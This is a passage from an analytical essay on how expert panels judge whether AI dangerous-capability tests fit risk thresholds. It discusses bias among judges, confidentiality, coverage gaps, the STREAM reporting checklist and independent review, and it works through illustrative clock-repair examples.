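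Counting shared members finds only the most obvious overlap, because people on different panels may still have had the same training. An organiser can find out how much this matters by having experts from different backgrounds rate the same material separately. *Beyond the Dirty Dozen* describes a similar exercise for biological agents. Researchers working within NATO's Biomedical Advisory Council gave 12 groups of biodefence experts in six countries the same detailed instructions and asked them to score known agents from 0 to 3 on 12 attributes, to test whether the scores were reproducible.

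A threshold panel could copy this design on a smaller scale, with perhaps three groups in three countries rating the same 40 tasks. If experts from different groups agreed at least as much as experts within the same group, the organiser could worry less about where the experts had trained.

Money can also bias judges. Nemesys does this work for the developers whose models it helps to test, and Reflection notes that the client can adjust the weights in the Beam rubric to suit its interests. That is reasonable if the client chooses the weights before the trial, but choosing them afterwards could change the result, particularly in a trial this small. One participant accounted for about 85% of the total score of the group that used Kimi K3, the rival model, so that group's score depended heavily on how the rubric weighted that person's strengths and weaknesses.

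There is no sign that Nemesys favours its clients, and the Amazon study did find material uplift for radiological weapons. Specialists could also be biased in the other direction, because someone who has spent years warning about a threat may be too ready to see it, and demand for such specialists rises when people are worried. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives sample wording for graders that includes a short statement about payment and conflicts of interest, which alignment judges could also use.

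### Secret tasks and secret reasons

Ackerman and colleagues published the nine categories and 27 elements of their scheme but allow only vetted users to see the ordered list of 117 tasks, because the list could give an attacker a step-by-step blueprint. This restriction seems right, but it prevents outsiders from noticing a missing task, though they can still point out a missing category.

Nondisclosure terms can hide the reasons for a judgment as well as the tasks. Ackerman and colleagues included operational subjects, such as avoiding detection, partly because models had given a lot of operational help in the team's earlier experiments. They say nondisclosure and security concerns prevent them from describing those experiments or attributing them to anyone, so readers have to take this part of the argument on trust. But the decision is easy to defend on other grounds, since an attack fails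 if the police catch the attacker early.

Classified knowledge causes more trouble because it can affect a panel's discussion. Suppose one of ten clock repairers has read a manufacturer's confidential report and knows that the usual way of letting down a mainspring fails on one common type of clock. She places a task about it at Level 2 and the other nine place it at Level 1, but she can't tell them her reason. Asking members to argue for their levels, as in Massachusetts, would make her look as if she had no case. If the others deferred to her, anybody with a security clearance could change a rating without giving a reason.

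It would be better for a second person with the same access to check her reason in private. The organiser could then say publicly that one rating depended on confidential information and that another expert had confirmed it.

A panel of only cleared members would avoid this difficulty but might have other weaknesses. According to the Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*, American intelligence analysts who assess biological threats have only limited, ad hoc relationships with science advisers. Many assessments, inside and outside government, also focus on narrow technical details and neglect the social and scientific factors that affect what terrorists can do. A clearance is therefore useful to a judge but doesn't replace laboratory experience.

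### How partial access hides a gap

Security rules may also stop a judge from seeing the whole set of tasks. Suppose an organiser divides 40 clock-repair tasks among three groups of judges. The first group sees 16 tasks on diagnosis, the second sees 12 on taking the clock apart and cleaning it, and the third sees 12 on repairing worn parts and adjusting the finished clock. No task covers putting the wheels back between the plates, but each group could assume that another group has that task.

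The organiser asks each group whether its part leaves anything out. The second group has no task on reassembly but assumes the third group has one, since reassembly comes after the repairs. The third group assumes reassembly belongs with taking the clock apart, because it is the same work in reverse. Both groups answer that their part is complete. Every task could have a perfect CVR, and the organiser could truthfully report that all the judges approved the coverage, even though no task covers reassembly, which every such repair needs.

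Even with more overlap between judges, there may be no judge who sees both categories in a neighbouring pair. Suppose six judges each see three of the nine categories in the bacterial scheme, chosen at random. The chance that a particular judge sees both categories in a given pair is 3/9 × 2/8, or 1/12, so the chance that none of the six does is (11/12)^6, or 59%. A gap between those two categories would probably go unnoticed, however good the judges were.

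The simplest solution is to let at least two judges see everything. If the rules don't allow that, the organiser can give every judge the full level description and a list of short, harmless task titles. The organiser can also ask each group to write down what it assumes the other groups are covering. In the clock example, the second group would write "reassembly", and the organiser would look for a task on it and find none. This takes a few minutes and doesn't require anyone to see a restricted task.

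### What the reporting standard leaves out

Most outsiders will never see the tasks or meet the judges, so they depend on the report a developer publishes with a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist of 28 criteria for such reports, written with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, companies and civil society. It covers the quality of the reporting, so a report on a bad test can meet every criterion if it gives readers enough information to tell that the test is bad.

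Two of the 28 criteria come close to covering alignment ratings. For full credit on the first, a developer must briefly explain why a test is a suitable measure of the dangerous ability. The second covers agreement among the people who grade a model's answers, with partial credit for stating whether agreement was high and full credit for giving a suitable statistic, such as kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. None of the criteria requires a developer to report the level of agreement on whether the tasks fit the threshold.

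In the sample wording, an imaginary developer justifies a virology test by explaining that its expert consultants often describe troubleshooting as a necessary step. This is an alignment rating, but it omits the number of experts, their votes and whether they answered separately. The developer could have written that eight of nine virologists, answering separately, called troubleshooting essential. That would be hardly any longer and would reveal nothing dangerous.

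In another sample, reviewers checked a set of questions and its grading rubrics, and the developer then discarded five questions on which the reviewers disagreed. Removing them makes the grading more reliable, but if all five concerned the same laboratory step, the test may no longer cover it. A developer that follows this example should also report which subjects the discarded questions covered.

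Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report met the criterion partly or fully. No report met any of the other seven. No report gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion.

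Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions as covering knowledge of biological weapons and specific steps in making them. That description doesn't show whether the questions required reasoning or only recall of facts, so an outside expert couldn't have used it to assign the test a level.

The other example is SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI used a version in which the model chose one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on a slightly different set of questions and required them to pick out all the correct answers. o3 then scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The new format made the test harder and revealed a difference between the models that did not appear on the easier version. A developer that changes a task's format needs a new judgment of its level, even if experts have approved the original.

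Applying the checklist also takes judgment. Two analysts usually rated each test separately, then all three authors met to settle disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. But all three had helped write STREAM, and the paper's main text gives no initial agreement rate. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could reach different verdicts.

Their comparison covers three reports from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so it isn't evidence of what developers publish now. It also can't show whether developers report expert agreement on how well tasks fit a threshold, because STREAM doesn't include that question. One added line would cover how many experts judged the fit and how far they agreed.

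### A finding of danger and a finding of safety

How much an outsider needs to know depends on what the developer has concluded. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra meets the company's Critical cyber threshold because, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems on its own.

Since this is one of two routes to the Critical level, gaps in the tests for the other can't undermine the finding. The finding depends on whether the systems in the tests were well enough protected, and numerous enough, to qualify. To check that judgment, an outsider would want to know who made it, whether they worked for OpenAI and how many of them disagreed. In August, OpenAI had based its earlier doubt about Astra on a combination of test results and expert assessments, but its description included none of these details.

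Most outsiders can't repeat the tests, because OpenAI planned to limit initial access for advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. But if OpenAI's judges matched the tasks to too high a capability threshold, the result is a false alarm, which wouldn't put a dangerous model on the market without safeguards.

Astra's system card, the safety report published with the model, includes a dated list of changes (OpenAI, 2026). Other developers should include one too. An entry for 22 September records that OpenAI had updated some tests of the model's behaviour and added results for the new versions. An expert's rating applies only to the version of a task that the expert saw, so a list like this would help outsiders notice when a rating of a threshold task is out of date.

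Reflection came to the opposite kind of conclusion about Beam. It rated the model's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or add to the threat from comparable models whose weights anyone can download. For a finding of safety, coverage matters much more, since one untested route could be the dangerous one. This is how the biology part of its report compares with some of the items in STREAM:

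| Item | What Reflection provides |
|---|---|
| What each test measures, and its limits | An explanation for every test |
| Number of questions, and whether they are a subset | Both, for example 107 of the 279 questions in the virology test |
| Sample question | None |
| Comparison with people | Expert scores for the four tests of knowledge |
| Agreement between human graders | None, because one expert graded all 20 plans |

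The last row goes slightly beyond STREAM, which covers sets of test questions and excludes trials with human participants. Reflection's reporting is fairly good by this standard, and better in several respects than the reporting Reed and colleagues found in 2025. But its biology section includes no expert ratings of how well the tests match the definition of "Limited".

The section discloses a gap in coverage that its readers can't assess. Two outside influenza specialists and Nemesys's own experts wrote the rubric for the participants' plans, and they omitted several key indicators so that it wouldn't help an attacker. If Beam had been particularly helpful with one of the omitted steps, the trial would not have measured that help. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero on the remaining indicators, so the omission probably made little difference this time, but it could matter a lot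 with a stronger model. The graders could have used a complete rubric in private while Reflection published a shortened one.

### Government institutes and outside panels

*STREAM (ChemBio)* lets a developer withhold sensitive details without losing credit if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and that body provides a statement about them. These institutes are well suited to this role because they can employ people with security clearances and compare several developers' tasks.

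The value of such a statement depends heavily on how much detail it gives. "The institute reviewed the biological tasks" could mean that one employee skimmed them just before release. A useful statement might report that four specialists rated all 60 tasks before seeing the developer's own ratings, placed 49 of them at the threshold, and found one step that no task covered. The institute could publish these details, along with the kappa between the two sets of ratings, without revealing any task.

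An institute that relies on developers for voluntary access isn't fully independent, since harsh statements might make them less willing to cooperate. It may also hire from the same small group of experts. Even so, an outside check is worth having when internal ones are weak. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve developers 0% for involving internal auditors in their safety frameworks.

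A vetted panel from outside government and the company could include people an institute can't hire, such as foreign scientists or retired practitioners. Developers could share the cost of one standing panel, which would also make their results easier to compare. But a mistaken belief on the panel would then affect every developer. Replacing a third of the members each year and occasionally giving the same tasks to a second panel would reduce that risk.

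All judges' contracts should let them state publicly whether they accept the developer's summary of their ratings. Otherwise a developer could report broad agreement when three of its eight judges had objected, and those three could not publicly dispute it.

### Publishing ratings without the tasks

A developer can publish a good deal about a panel's work without publishing the tasks. The counts that Ackerman and colleagues published for each category already allow some useful checks:

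| Category | Tasks | Queries | Queries per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an agent | 8 | 133 | 16.6 |
| Production | 20 | 268 | 13.4 |
| Acquisition | 24 | 279 | 11.6 |
| Operational security | 13 | 95 | 7.3 |
| Attack enhancement | 5 | 30 | 6.0 |

Outsiders can see that the last two categories have fewer queries per task and can ask why. Part of the reason may be that the researchers removed queries that applied to terrorism in general, as questions about avoiding the police often do. That would be reasonable, but a developer with no other benchmark would still need another way to test those abilities.

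For each category, a panel could also publish the number of "essential" votes, the levels the judges chose and how closely they agreed. The organiser would need to be careful with anything more detailed. An attacker would learn where to concentrate from a public table showing that every expert considered one step essential and thought AI could help with it extensively. If only one member of a very small panel is known to work on a subject, readers could also work out which votes were theirs.

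Readers also need some assurance that the panel rated the same tasks the developer used. Before testing a model, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the task file. If anyone changed a task afterwards, the file would no longer match the published code, and an institute with access to the file could check this in seconds.

### Harmless substitutes

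Using harmless tasks lets outsiders check everything, but those tasks must be close enough to the dangerous ones to stand in for them. Reflection's results allow a rough comparison between the two kinds of task. SecureBio's virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, while its newer Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. Beam beat the reported expert score by 31 percentage points on the virology test and by 30 on the pathogen test.

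The order of the models differed between the two tests. GLM-5.2, a competing model, was more than four points ahead of Beam on the virology test and slightly behind it on the less hazardous one. A difference of that size on about 100 questions could easily be luck. The less hazardous test therefore seems to give similar results for written questions about laboratory problems, but this compares only two tests and doesn't cover tasks such as planning an attack.

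Substitutes can also help outsiders check the judges. An organiser could mix 20 harmless tasks with 40 restricted ones, have the same panel rate all 60, and publish the harmless tasks with every judge's ratings and reasons. Any virologist could rate those 20 and compare the results. If several outside experts thought the panel had placed the public tasks a level too high, they would have good reason to doubt its ratings of the restricted ones. The organiser should choose the 20 before anyone rates them and shouldn't tell the judges which tasks it will publish, since they may rate those more carefully.
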